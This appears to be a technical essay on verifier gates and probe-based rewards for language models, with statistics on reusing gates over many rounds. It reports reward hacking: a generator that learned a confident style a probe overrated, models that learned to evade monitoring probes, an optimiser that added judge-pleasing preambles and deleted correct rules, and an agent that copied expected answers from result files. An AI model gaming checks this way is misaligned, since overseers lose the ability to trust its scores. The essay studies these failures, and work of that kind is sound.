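Developers could remove the limit by building a gate that never accepts a wrong output. If f is exactly 0, the precision formula gives 100% for every p above 0. False rejections then only add attempts, which use more compute, as long as the gate accepts some correct outputs. Stroebl and colleagues accept this for proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. It also holds for problems whose answers are easy to check exactly, such as Sudoku puzzles. However, *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls perfect verifiers of general use a rare exception.

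Even a proof checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If a model also translated the question into that statement, the translation needs its own check, because mistakes in it can pass just as wrong code can. Real software tests also miss some errors. When Ahmed and colleagues let the models revise patches against the actual tests for each bug, 6% of Claude's passing patches and 11% of GPT-4o's still broke other parts of the program.

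Lowering f lets the system attempt harder prompts at the same precision, but as long as f is above zero, some prompts will still be too hard. By the odds formula, 90% precision on the hard prompts in the example requires t/f to be 171. With t at 95%, f would have to be about 0.6% instead of 10%. For prompts that the generator solves once in 1,000 attempts, t/f would have to be about 9,000.

Asking more judges doesn't reliably lower f. Iyengar compared one vote with a majority of nine, with each vote drawn from a pool of eight language models. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, and the success rate with 64 answers per question rose by 4.8 percentage points. On mathematics problems, the majority helped very little and accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single vote did, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted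 by at least six of the eight judges.

The reply is strongest when the system makes only a few attempts. Iyengar proves that with N attempts, false accepts lower the success rate by at most N · f compared with a gate that has the same t and no false accepts, where f is averaged over the prompts. At f = 0.1%, the loss is at most 1 percentage point with ten attempts, but it could be almost the entire success rate with 1,000.

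Capping attempts also loses fewer solved problems than one might expect. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. If the plan already gives k attempts to a problem with success rate p, one more helps only if the first k all fail, so it adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number solved. This gain is greatest when p is 1/(k + 1). The best plan gives few or no attempts to problems that are nearly hopeless at the available budget. In tests that used a reliable gate and estimated difficulty from a related model's past results, moving attempts towards solvable problems raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. That improvement almost disappeared when the gate had a false-accept rate of 5%.

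## What happens when the generator is trained on the predictor's verdicts?

Selection only picks from what the generator already writes, and best-of-n makes any one kind of error at most n times as common. Training on the predictor's scores changes what the generator writes, so it has no such limit.

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a group of outputs for each prompt, the predictor scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scored outputs more likely. A simple version called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each output's reward r with the average reward of the other outputs in its group of G:

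A_i = r_i − (sum of the other rewards)/(G − 1)

This difference is the output's *advantage*. The algorithm raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage, lowers it for those with a negative one, and then repeats the process with the updated generator.

The changes compound with each update. Suppose one patch in 10,000 has a certain fault, and each update multiplies the odds of that fault by 1.15. After 100 updates the odds are about 1.2 million times as high, and 99% of the generator's patches have the fault. The algorithm can reinforce an error only if the generator sometimes makes it, but training can gradually lead the generator to errors it didn't make at first. All outputs come from the same weights, so rewarding slightly misleading patches can also make very misleading ones more likely.

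Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting generator, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence. The generator that best trades off score against this penalty writes each output y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(s(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the output's starting probability and s(y) is its score. An output that scores 0.5 higher than another therefore gains on it by a factor of e^(0.5/β). With β = 0.1 the factor is about 150. With β = 0.001, the value in the next experiment, it is e^500, so in practice only the length of training limits the change.

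### The same probe as a selector and as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested one probe in both roles. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers, each exactly once, to reach a target. An exact verifier, a program that checks the equation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong answer and 0 for no readable answer.

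Training the model for 100 steps with the verifier's score as the reward raised the share of problems it solved from 29% to 55%. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the trained model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before its answer. On held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 over all outputs and averaged 0.93 when computed for each problem separately.

The probe worked well for selection. Best-of-16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Retrying until the score reached 0.95, up to a limit of 16 attempts, did equally well and took 6.3 attempts on average. When about half of the answers were accepted, 98% of those were correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its own probe, best-of-16 raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points.

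Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the small model on the probe's score alone, using the verifier only to monitor progress. Run A started from the model they had already trained with the verifier, and run B started from the weaker version from before that training.

| Step | Run A, probe | Run A, verifier | Run B, probe | Run B, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
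| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the verifier's score dropped only after about 40 steps, as the probe's score rose towards 1. In run B, the verifier's score fell mostly in the first 20 steps.

The verifier figures in the table come from the training log. Yeung and Ramaswamy call them accuracy, but they are probably average verifier scores, in which a readable wrong answer still earns 0.1. If all the wrong answers were readable, run A's final score of 0.32 would mean that about 25% of its answers were correct, and run B's 0.17 would mean about 7%. These estimates fit a separate evaluation of only the first answer in each output, where accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B.

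The paper's headline losses, 25 points for run A and 22 for run B, mix the two measures. Run A's first-answer accuracy fell by 31 points.

### What the model learned to write

After run B, the model wrote answers that sounded careful but were mostly wrong. Asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the verifier-trained model answered 97 − 46 + 11, which is correct. Run B's model opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and comes to 137.

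Yeung and Ramaswamy measured this style by counting how many of seven markers each output contained, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and verification words such as "perfect". They compared run B's final model with the verifier-trained model, whose outputs they had used to fit the probe.

| | Verifier-trained model | After run B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with full marks from the verifier | 60.7% | 7.7% |
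| Average number of markers | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Outputs with at least three markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

These are two different models, not the start and end of one run, because run B began from the weaker model. The fall in the correlation is also less informative than it looks, because there is little variation left to correlate when every output has at least three markers and few are correct.

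The probe must have used information besides the style of correct answers, though Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that it had learned that style and none of the mathematics. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.7, far below the probe's 0.98. In the verifier-trained model's outputs, about 17% of correct answers and 12.5% of wrong ones had at least three markers, so the markers alone barely separate them. Training produced outputs for which the probe's other information was misleading too.

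Some of the rise in the score may have come from changes in the generator's activations for the same text, rather than from changes in what it wrote. The probe's weights stayed fixed, but it read the activations of a copy of the generator that the researchers replaced with the latest version each round. Scoring the final outputs with the original model's activations would show how much each kind of change contributed.

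The paper also argues that training made the probe's direction, the pattern of activations it looks for, influence the model's answers. Before run A, pushing the activations in this direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. After run A, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. With about 100 test cases, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Most of it also came from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 24% to 17%, while the probe's direction raised it by less than 2 points.

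### Four ways to use the probe in training

Yeung and Ramaswamy compared using the probe as the only reward with three arrangements that keep the verifier.

| Arrangement | Role of the probe | First answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | Its score is the reward | 23.6% in run A, 7.3% in run B |
| Probe times verifier | The reward is the product of the two scores | 61.1% |
| Probe as filter | It picks 4 of 8 outputs, and the verifier scores those | 59.8% |
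| Probe as baseline | It sets the level against which the algorithm compares the verifier's score | Not tested |
| Verifier alone, for comparison | None | 58.3% |

The first row comes from a different evaluation, in which the verifier-trained model scored 55.0% instead of 58.3%. Although the gains of 2.8 points for the product and 1.5 for the filter are not statistically significant when the analysis uses one output per problem, neither arrangement caused a collapse.

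In the product arrangement, a wrong answer's reward is at most 0.1, however high its probe score. A wrong answer can still get more than a correct one if the correct one's probe score is very low. For example, a wrong answer with a probe score of 1 gets 0.1, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.05 gets 0.05. Giving wrong answers 0 instead of 0.1 would prevent this, although training would still favour correct answers written in the style that the probe scores highly.

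Wrong outputs that the probe overrates pass the filter and stay in the training group, where the verifier gives them low scores, so training pushes the generator away from the errors that the probe misses. However, the filter also removes correct outputs with low probe scores, and the generator may stop writing them.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the filter halved the number of answers per output, from 1.83 to 0.91, and suggest that the model learned to commit to an answer early. This explanation may be wrong, because they report in their appendix that the training code in related experiments ended every output at its first answer, so training could not have rewarded or punished further answers. They trace the extra answers to a mismatch in the evaluation code. Their claim that run A learned to ramble may be wrong for the same reason.

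The baseline arrangement replaces the other outputs' rewards in the RLOO formula with their probe scores, so the advantage becomes

A_i = (verifier's score for output i) − (average probe score of the other outputs)

The second term, b, does not depend on output i. Its average effect on the update is therefore zero:

Σ π(y) · b · ∇log π(y) = b · ∇Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

Here π(y) is the probability that the generator produces y, the sum is over all possible outputs, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. A bad probe would make the updates noisier but would not change their average direction, so training does not reward outputs for fooling the probe.

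Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude from these results that the less the probe's score drives the training updates, the better the outcome. But the only arrangement that failed was also the only one without the verifier, so the missing verifier could also explain the failure. They could have separated the two explanations by training on outputs that the probe selected, with no verifier. They also recommend the three protected arrangements for tasks such as open-ended writing, where no exact verifier exists, even though all three need one as tested or proposed.

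### Is read-only use safe?

The paper's other conclusion is that a probe is safe if it only selects outputs and plays no part in training. The evidence comes from selection at n = 16, which rarely returns an output from the top 0.1% of scores, so it could easily miss a flaw in the probe at those scores. The high precision at an acceptance rate of 50% doesn't rule out such a flaw either.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from harder selection on another task. Probes chose among a model's attempts to fix factual errors in its own answers, and the success rate rose as n increased to 256, the largest value tried. A majority vote first decided whether to correct or retract each claim, so the probes chose only among the attempts that took the winning action.

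Even when the predictor's score is not used in training, the generator can change for other reasons. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a probe to the weaker model and applied it to the model they had trained with the verifier. Its AUROC was 0.95, and best-of-16 accuracy was only 1.8 points lower than with the newer probe. Training the generator towards correct answers therefore did the probe little harm, unlike training it on the probe's own score. However, the evidence on training is narrow, because both runs that collapsed used the same small model, puzzle and training algorithm.

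### Training runs that did not collapse

Other researchers have used probes to train generators and got the improvements they wanted. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with two sets of probes. One set flags doubtful claims in the model's long answers. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and the other set supplies the reward by estimating whether the retraction or correction succeeded.

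The complete system, which included best-of-32, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the errors that those retractions and corrections resolved. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by about 31%, so most of the 58% did not come from training on the probes.

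In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and a probe on a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model estimated whether the answer met each one. After 800 steps, the trained model's average score on 100 held-out questions, as judged by GPT-4o, had risen from 0.232 to 0.643.

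In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the generator writes tasks for training other models. A task is useful if a particular solver succeeds on one to three of eight attempts, and a probe predicts this from the task. For programming puzzles, 30 steps of training on the probe's predictions raised the share of useful tasks from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by running the solver. The probes were weak, with a balanced accuracy of 0.59 to 0.66 (guessing gives 0.5). Even a weak predictor can help if the generator isn't optimized too strongly for its score. Training on the solver's actual results reached only 14.0%, perhaps because few tasks were useful at first and the probe's graded score gives the algorithm more to compare.

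In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a probe to filter outputs during training. The probe detects padding, which they define as reasoning that continues after the model could already give the correct answer. Rewards were based on an exact check of the answer, but outputs with a high padding score received none. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the probe flagged 27% of outputs after ordinary training and 8% after filtered training. A GPT-4.1 judge that didn't see the probe's scores rated 49% of outputs as free of padding after ordinary training and 73% after filtered training.

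| Experiment | Model the probe reads | Other safeguards in training | Length | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe alone | Latest copy of the generator | Very weak KL penalty | 100 steps | Most correct answers lost |
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen starting model | Judges for legibility and relevance | 360 steps | Little change on standard benchmarks |
| Xie and colleagues | Separate frozen model | Written criteria for each question, KL penalty | 800 steps | Worse results with larger judges |
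| Wolf and colleagues | Frozen starting model | Test that the task is valid, KL penalty | 30 steps | Much less varied tasks |
| Parekh and Goyal | Frozen starting model | Exact check of the answer | 256 steps or three passes over the data | Possibly fewer correct programs |

None of these experiments directly contradicts the collapse on Countdown, because none used a probe for the correctness of whole answers as the only reward.

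### Does freezing the model that the probe reads prevent exploitation?

If the probe reads a frozen model, its score depends only on the text, so the generator can't raise the score by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues checked for such changes after training. The corrections their reward probes selected were just as good when the probes read the trained model's activations as when they read the original model's, which suggests that training had not shifted the activations in a way that made the probes less reliable.

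The generator can still find text that the predictor overrates, as generators did with the fixed reward models in OpenAI's experiments. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which the reward was the model's certainty about each next word. When a frozen copy of the starting model measured this certainty, the generator learned by about step 100 to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score.

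That paper found no exploitation when the scorer was the current generator. But *Two is better than one* (2026) found that the same kind of reward, also computed with the current generator, led to short template answers of about 100 tokens when it was the only reward. So neither freezing the scorer nor updating it is enough to prevent exploitation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also found that models can learn to evade simple probes that monitor them during training.

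### What extra checks miss

An additional check helps only with what it measures. Wolf and colleagues tested whether each programming puzzle ran, and the share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91%. But neither this test nor the probe rewarded variety, and after training 74% of the puzzles were about sorting. Before training, the most common topic accounted for 32%.

The probe also missed part of what it was supposed to measure. In another experiment, the generator planted bugs in real software projects for a solver to repair. On the projects used in training, the share of bugs that the solver always fixed fell from 61% to 18%. The share of useful bugs, which the solver fixed in some attempts but not others, rose only from 22% to 27%, while the share it never fixed rose from 17% to 55%. The generator had mainly learned to avoid easy bugs. On projects it hadn't seen, the useful share doubled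 from 10% to 20%, but the 10% was only 6 of 61 bugs.

Wolf and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by adding a second probe. They trained it to recognise puzzles that the first probe had wrongly rated useful, along with others on the overused topic, and used the lower of the two probes' scores as the reward. In a single run, the largest topic's share returned to 32%, and 15.3% of puzzles were useful, still well above the original 10.1%.

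The second probe failed when Wolf and colleagues used it alone. Only 1.8% of the resulting puzzles were useful, and the solver got 89% of all puzzles right on every attempt. The generator had switched to exploiting a different weakness. Taking the lower of two scores helps because a bad output must then score well on both predictors, but the two must have different weaknesses. When the researchers took the lower score from two ordinary probes for usefulness, the largest topic's share fell only from 74% to 69%.

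In Parekh and Goyal's experiments, an exact check of the answer prevented the reward from favouring wrong programs, but the filter against padding may still have discarded some correct ones. Under ordinary training, the third of outputs with the most padding were correct about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the third with the least. A filter against padding therefore tends to discard outputs that are more likely to be right. Final accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 18.3% with the filter and 21.4% without it, a difference of four problems out of 131. On GSM8K, accuracy was higher with the filter, at 83.0% compared with 77.8%. Each condition had only one training run, so neither difference is strong evidence.

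### Were the other runs simply too short?

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change their result. However, the number of steps is a poor measure of how much training has changed a model. Xie and colleagues trained for 800 steps, eight times as many as Yeung and Ramaswamy, but their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth as large, so the total change to the model could have been similar. Xie and colleagues also used a KL penalty 20 times as strong, though the two training setups differ in other ways.

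Wolf and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, β. Their generator for mathematics tasks produced more useful tasks than before training when β was 0.1, but it collapsed when β was 0.02. Some of the other runs might therefore also have failed with a weaker penalty.

One of the judges tested by Xie and colleagues, a probe on a model with 8 billion parameters, was already showing signs of failing. It agreed with GPT-4o on fixed answers more often than the smaller probe did, but the generator trained on its scores reached only 0.506, compared with 0.643 for the smaller probe. In the eight groups of answers the researchers examined at the end, it gave nearly the same high reward to every answer in a group, so the training algorithm had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

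Xie and colleagues suggest that this lack of variation explains the worse result. But the judge also overrated the generator's answers, giving them very high rewards when GPT-4o scored the generator at about 0.5. One would expect this if the generator had learned to exploit the judge. Either way, the judge's accuracy before training was a bad guide to how well it would train a generator.

GPT-4o also supplied the labels for fitting these probes, so its scores, like a gold model's, would not reveal errors it shares with the probes. Two other checks make it unlikely that such errors explain the whole gain. Members of the research team preferred the trained model's answer in 72 of 100 cases, without knowing which model had written which answer. The trained model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

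Even a real improvement does not prove that the predictor's scores caused it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) measures how much models improve when training rewards them at random. A run with random rewards would be a useful control for any experiment that trains on a predictor.

### When is real improvement easier than exploitation?

Prasad and colleagues suggest that their training worked because the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes. That could explain much of the difference between the experiments. Retracting a doubtful claim, leaving out padding and writing a less trivial puzzle are mostly choices about what to write, and a capable model can make them without learning much. Solving more Countdown puzzles requires better arithmetic and search, which are hard for a model with half a billion parameters, but it can easily add phrases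 such as "step by step".

If this explanation is right, a predictor is riskier as a reward when the generator is already near the limit of its ability. Run A fits this, since the model had already learned from the verifier for 100 steps. But no experiment here varied the difficulty of real improvement while keeping the predictor and training method the same, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

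A developer can still limit the damage by measuring true success during training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends external checks for models trained on signals such as their own certainty. In run A, checking a few hundred outputs with the verifier every 20 steps would have revealed the fall by step 60, in time to return to an earlier version. Returning to the best version in the table, from step 20, would have avoided the collapse, but 20 steps of training on the probe had raised the verifier score only from 0.572 to 0.582.

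## What goes wrong when the same gate is used over many rounds?

Developers usually reuse a gate. They test one change after another against it, retrain its predictor on the outcomes of accepted outputs, and replace the predictor if its record looks poor. Even if the generator's weights never change, this reuse can let changes that passed by luck accumulate and leave wrong rejections uncorrected. It can also favour predictors that influence outcomes over ones that forecast them well.

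### Lucky changes

Suppose the company tries 100 rewrites of its coding assistant's instructions, hoping to improve the assistant. The gate now applies to whole versions of the assistant instead of single patches. It tests each version on the same 100 bugs and accepts a version if it fixes more of them than the best one so far. The assistant's true success rate is 40%, and none of the rewrites changes it. Each rewrite only changes which bugs the assistant fixes, so scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points.

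The kth rewrite passes only if it scores highest among k + 1 equally good versions, which has probability 1/(k + 1). The expected number of useless rewrites that pass is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

or about 3.5 if we allow for ties, which fail. The best recorded score climbs from about 40% to about 52%, although the assistant is no better. That inflated record then blocks real progress, because a rewrite that truly raised the success rate to 45% would beat a score of 52% only about 7% of the time.

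The company could avoid the inflated record by retesting the old version for each comparison. But then the result for a useless rewrite is almost a coin toss, and about 47 of the 100 pass. A harmful rewrite that lowers the success rate from 40% to 38% still has a 36% chance of passing, so the assistant can get worse even though every accepted change looked like an improvement.

The problem grows when developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a coin-flip label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 most strongly correlated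 into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63% because they had used the holdout to choose the features.

### Limiting what each test reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is *Thresholdout*, an algorithm that answers the developer's questions about the holdout so that the developer never sees it directly. For each question, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-data experiment.

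The accompanying proof allows a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but its constants are impractical. For 100 questions, an error of at most 5 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires and say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

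A simpler option is to tell the developer only whether each change passed. Dwork and colleagues analyse this by counting the possible sequences of pass/fail answers. With fewer possible sequences, there are fewer versions the developer could end up testing, and so fewer chances for one to fit the test by luck. The same argument gives the number of bugs the company would need to be 95% confident that all 100 tested versions score within 5 points of their true success rates.

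| What the developer does | Bugs needed |
|---|---|
| Fixes all 100 rewrites in advance | About 1,700 |
| Sees only pass or fail, and at most 4 rewrites pass | About 4,400 |
| Sees only pass or fail, with no limit on passes | About 14,600 |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Its leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

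A competitor can easily exploit an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random guesses at the hidden labels, keeping those that score above 50%, and submitting their majority vote. With 400 guesses and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote would score about 57% although its true accuracy is 50%. This gap between score and true accuracy grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. With the Ladder mechanism, the gap is at most on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of labels, even against a determined attacker.

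The practical version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two scores. For the coding assistant, that is about 7 points, which would reduce the expected number of useless rewrites that pass from about 3.5 to about one. But the gate would also reject more good rewrites. If the old version scored exactly 40%, a rewrite with a true success rate of 45% would pass a little over a third of the time instead of 82%.

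Reuse does not always cause much harm. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard when they examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest entry scores well above their previous best already follow the rule the Ladder enforces. An automatic search that keeps every tiny gain does not follow that rule.

### Agents that rewrite their own skills

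*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Wang, 2026) studies such a search in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent has a library of skills, each consisting of four settings such as a price ceiling. In each round, a language model proposes changes to skills that did badly. The gate accepts the new library only if its average reward on 20 held-out shopping tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher than the current library's.

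Over six runs, the average gain on the gate's own tasks was 0.0064. On a fresh set of 60 tasks, the final libraries lost 0.0486. We would expect this pattern if the gate had accepted lucky changes, but the evidence is weak. Noise could easily produce opposite signs at these sizes, although Wang, who gives no error bars, argues that it could not. With an average reward near 0.2, the standard error of a 20-task average can be as high as 0.09, or nearly 0.04 after pooling six runs. The loss is larger than the gain relative to its likely noise, but it might still be due to chance.

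The source of the 0.0064 gain is also unclear. Wang doesn't identify the six runs, and in the study's six main runs the accepted changes gained about 0.042 each.

An earlier version of the experiment had the opposite fault, a gate that was too hard to pass. The gate compared each new library's held-out score with the old library's score on the training tasks. In one run, the starting library scored 0.257 on the training tasks but 0.100 on the held-out tasks, and only one change passed. When Wang used held-out scores for both libraries, six changes passed.

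Wang also proves a bound on how long such an agent takes to improve. Let V₀ be the gap between the current held-out score and the maximum, and suppose each round has at least a probability p of proposing a change that gains at least Δ. The expected number of rounds needed to close the gap is then at most

V₀/(pΔ)

With a gap of 0.8, p = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, that is 400 rounds. But the proof counts gains only on the gate's own tasks, so it guarantees a higher gate score but not a better shopping agent. Wang's analysis of plateaus is more useful to a developer. If changes keep passing while scores on a separate set of tasks stop rising, the gate has stopped measuring real improvement. If changes stop passing instead, the agent has run out of good proposals.

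### A language model as the judge

The gate's errors can also be systematic. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of automatic prompt improvement for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One language model, the optimiser, rewrote an agent's instructions, and another judged the results.

The judge compared the agent's reasons with reference explanations and favoured certain standard terms. The optimiser then added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. In another case, a software error had reversed a label, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the wrong label.

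Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. With the original rubric, the judge matched the reference rating for 25 directories. Four rounds of rewording the rubric, which included stricter definitions and score limits for particular defects, gave 23 to 25 matches. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then gave 28.

Wahi's explanation is that a model may not follow the wording of a rubric but has to follow a fixed output order. That is plausible, but a difference of three directories could be luck, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. The final prompt also shows the danger of reuse, since it matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 directories used for tuning but 52% on all 54.

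In the design that Wahi recommends, fixed mechanical checks outrank the judge. Each proposed change to the instructions goes through three stages:

1. Software limits the number of edits and added examples, looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and checks that the output format still works. A change that fails any check goes no further, whatever the judge would have thought of it.
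2. A judge model reviews the text of the change, for example to see whether a new rule is general or merely memorises one test case.
3. The system applies the change and reruns the training cases. It undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

Over about 50 iterations, the system stopped or undid 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the judge but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases was therefore at least as important as checking the text.

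However, the judge's errors can still affect the rerun, because a judge model also decides whether each case passes in free-form contract work. None of the mechanical checks tests for wording aimed at the judge, so the preamble that raised the pass rate to 80% could get through them. The judge also gives its objections to the optimiser, which may revise a rejected change up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may only be better suited to that judge.

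The system withholds some cases from the optimiser to detect overfitting, but most of these holdouts contain only four to eight cases. In the largest, with 19 cases, the pass rate rose by 10.5 points, close to the 11.1-point rise on the training cases. Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but the holdout gain amounts to two extra passes, and rerunning an unchanged system often changed a result by one pass.

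Wahi's test suites have a safeguard that doesn't depend on the size of the holdout. They include a few cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is a warning sign. An agent with access to old result files scored 100% on 47 contract cases by copying the expected answers, including the one for an impossible case. Without access to those files, it scored 68.1%.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

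A gate also determines which outputs the developers can learn from. Users will probably report a faulty patch that the gate accepts, but nobody uses a correct patch that it rejects, so the developers don't find out about that mistake. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this for bail decisions, where researchers can see whether released defendants return to court but not whether detained defendants would have.

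Suppose the company sorts patches by type, such as changes to database code. After every 20 shipped patches of a type, it checks how many were correct. If fewer than 90% were, the gate rejects that type from then on. A type whose patches are correct 95% of the time has a 7.5% chance of getting fewer than 18 of 20 right in a given batch. If that happens, the company ships no more patches of that type, so it gets no new evidence that could reverse the decision. The chance that the gate permanently rejects this good type within ten batches is 54%.

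A type of patch that is correct only 80% of the time may survive a batch or two by luck. But the gate keeps accepting patches of that type, so evidence of their faults accumulates until the gate excludes the type. The gate therefore corrects its wrong acceptances over time but never corrects its wrong rejections. The precision of accepted patches can look excellent throughout, while the acceptance rate falls because the gate keeps rejecting types it should accept.

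Medicine has long had the same problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test for the disease.

One statistical correction gives more weight to accepted cases that resemble rejected ones. If the gate accepts one in five patches of some kind, each accepted patch of that kind counts five times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the outcomes of selected cases are enough to evaluate a decision rule. The recorded information must account for any link between selection and outcomes, and every kind of case must have some chance of being selected and some chance of being rejected.

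A human judge may not meet the first condition, because they may notice things that are not in the file. An automatic gate can meet it easily, because its decision depends only on a recorded score. But a fixed threshold breaks the second condition, because outputs below it are never accepted, and no weighting can make up for a complete lack of cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about cases that human experts always decide the same way. Random audits, which check some outputs regardless of score, can supply the missing outcomes.

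Without audits, the company can still evaluate a stricter gate. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, *contraction*, starts with the cases a lenient decision-maker accepted. It removes those a model rates as riskiest until the acceptance rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, then compares the failures. Similarly, records from a gate at 0.8 can show how a gate at 0.9 would have done, but not a gate at 0.7.

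The problem is smaller when developers can test rejected outputs without using them, for example by running withheld unit tests on rejected patches. It is most serious when developers can only see whether an output succeeded after months of use.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Some predictions affect the outcomes used to check them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely.

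Success predictors can have this effect if people see the scores. Suppose reviewers decide whether to keep each patch in the product, and the developers record kept patches as successes. Half of the patches are tidy. Without scores, reviewers keep 70% of the tidy patches and 30% of the others. When they see a score, the share they keep rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the score is above 50%, and falls by 2 percentage points for every 10 points below. This is a version of an example that Perdomo and colleagues solve exactly.

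A predictor fitted before reviewers see any scores gives tidy patches a 70% chance of being kept. Once reviewers see that score, they keep 74% of them. The developers retrain the predictor to predict 74%, reviewers then keep 74.8%, and with further retraining the score settles at 75%. The table compares this predictor with two others by mean squared error, counting a kept patch as 1 and any other as 0. Scores for untidy patches mirror those for tidy ones.

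| Predictor | Score for tidy patches | Tidy patches kept | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before reviewers see scores | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error in use | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The last predictor overstates how many tidy patches reviewers will keep, yet it has the lowest error because its extreme scores push reviewers towards more consistent decisions, which are easier to predict. A company that tested several predictors and kept the one with the lowest error in use would choose this one, even though its scores don't make the patches better at fixing bugs.

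*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits a new predictor's error into two parts, *learning* and *steering*. The learning part is its error on outcomes produced under the current predictor. The steering part is the change in error caused by the new predictor's own effect on outcomes. If the company replaces the retrained predictor with the one that predicts 83%, the learning part is 0.194, which is worse than the current error of 0.188. Steering then lowers the error by 0.011, leaving it below the current error.

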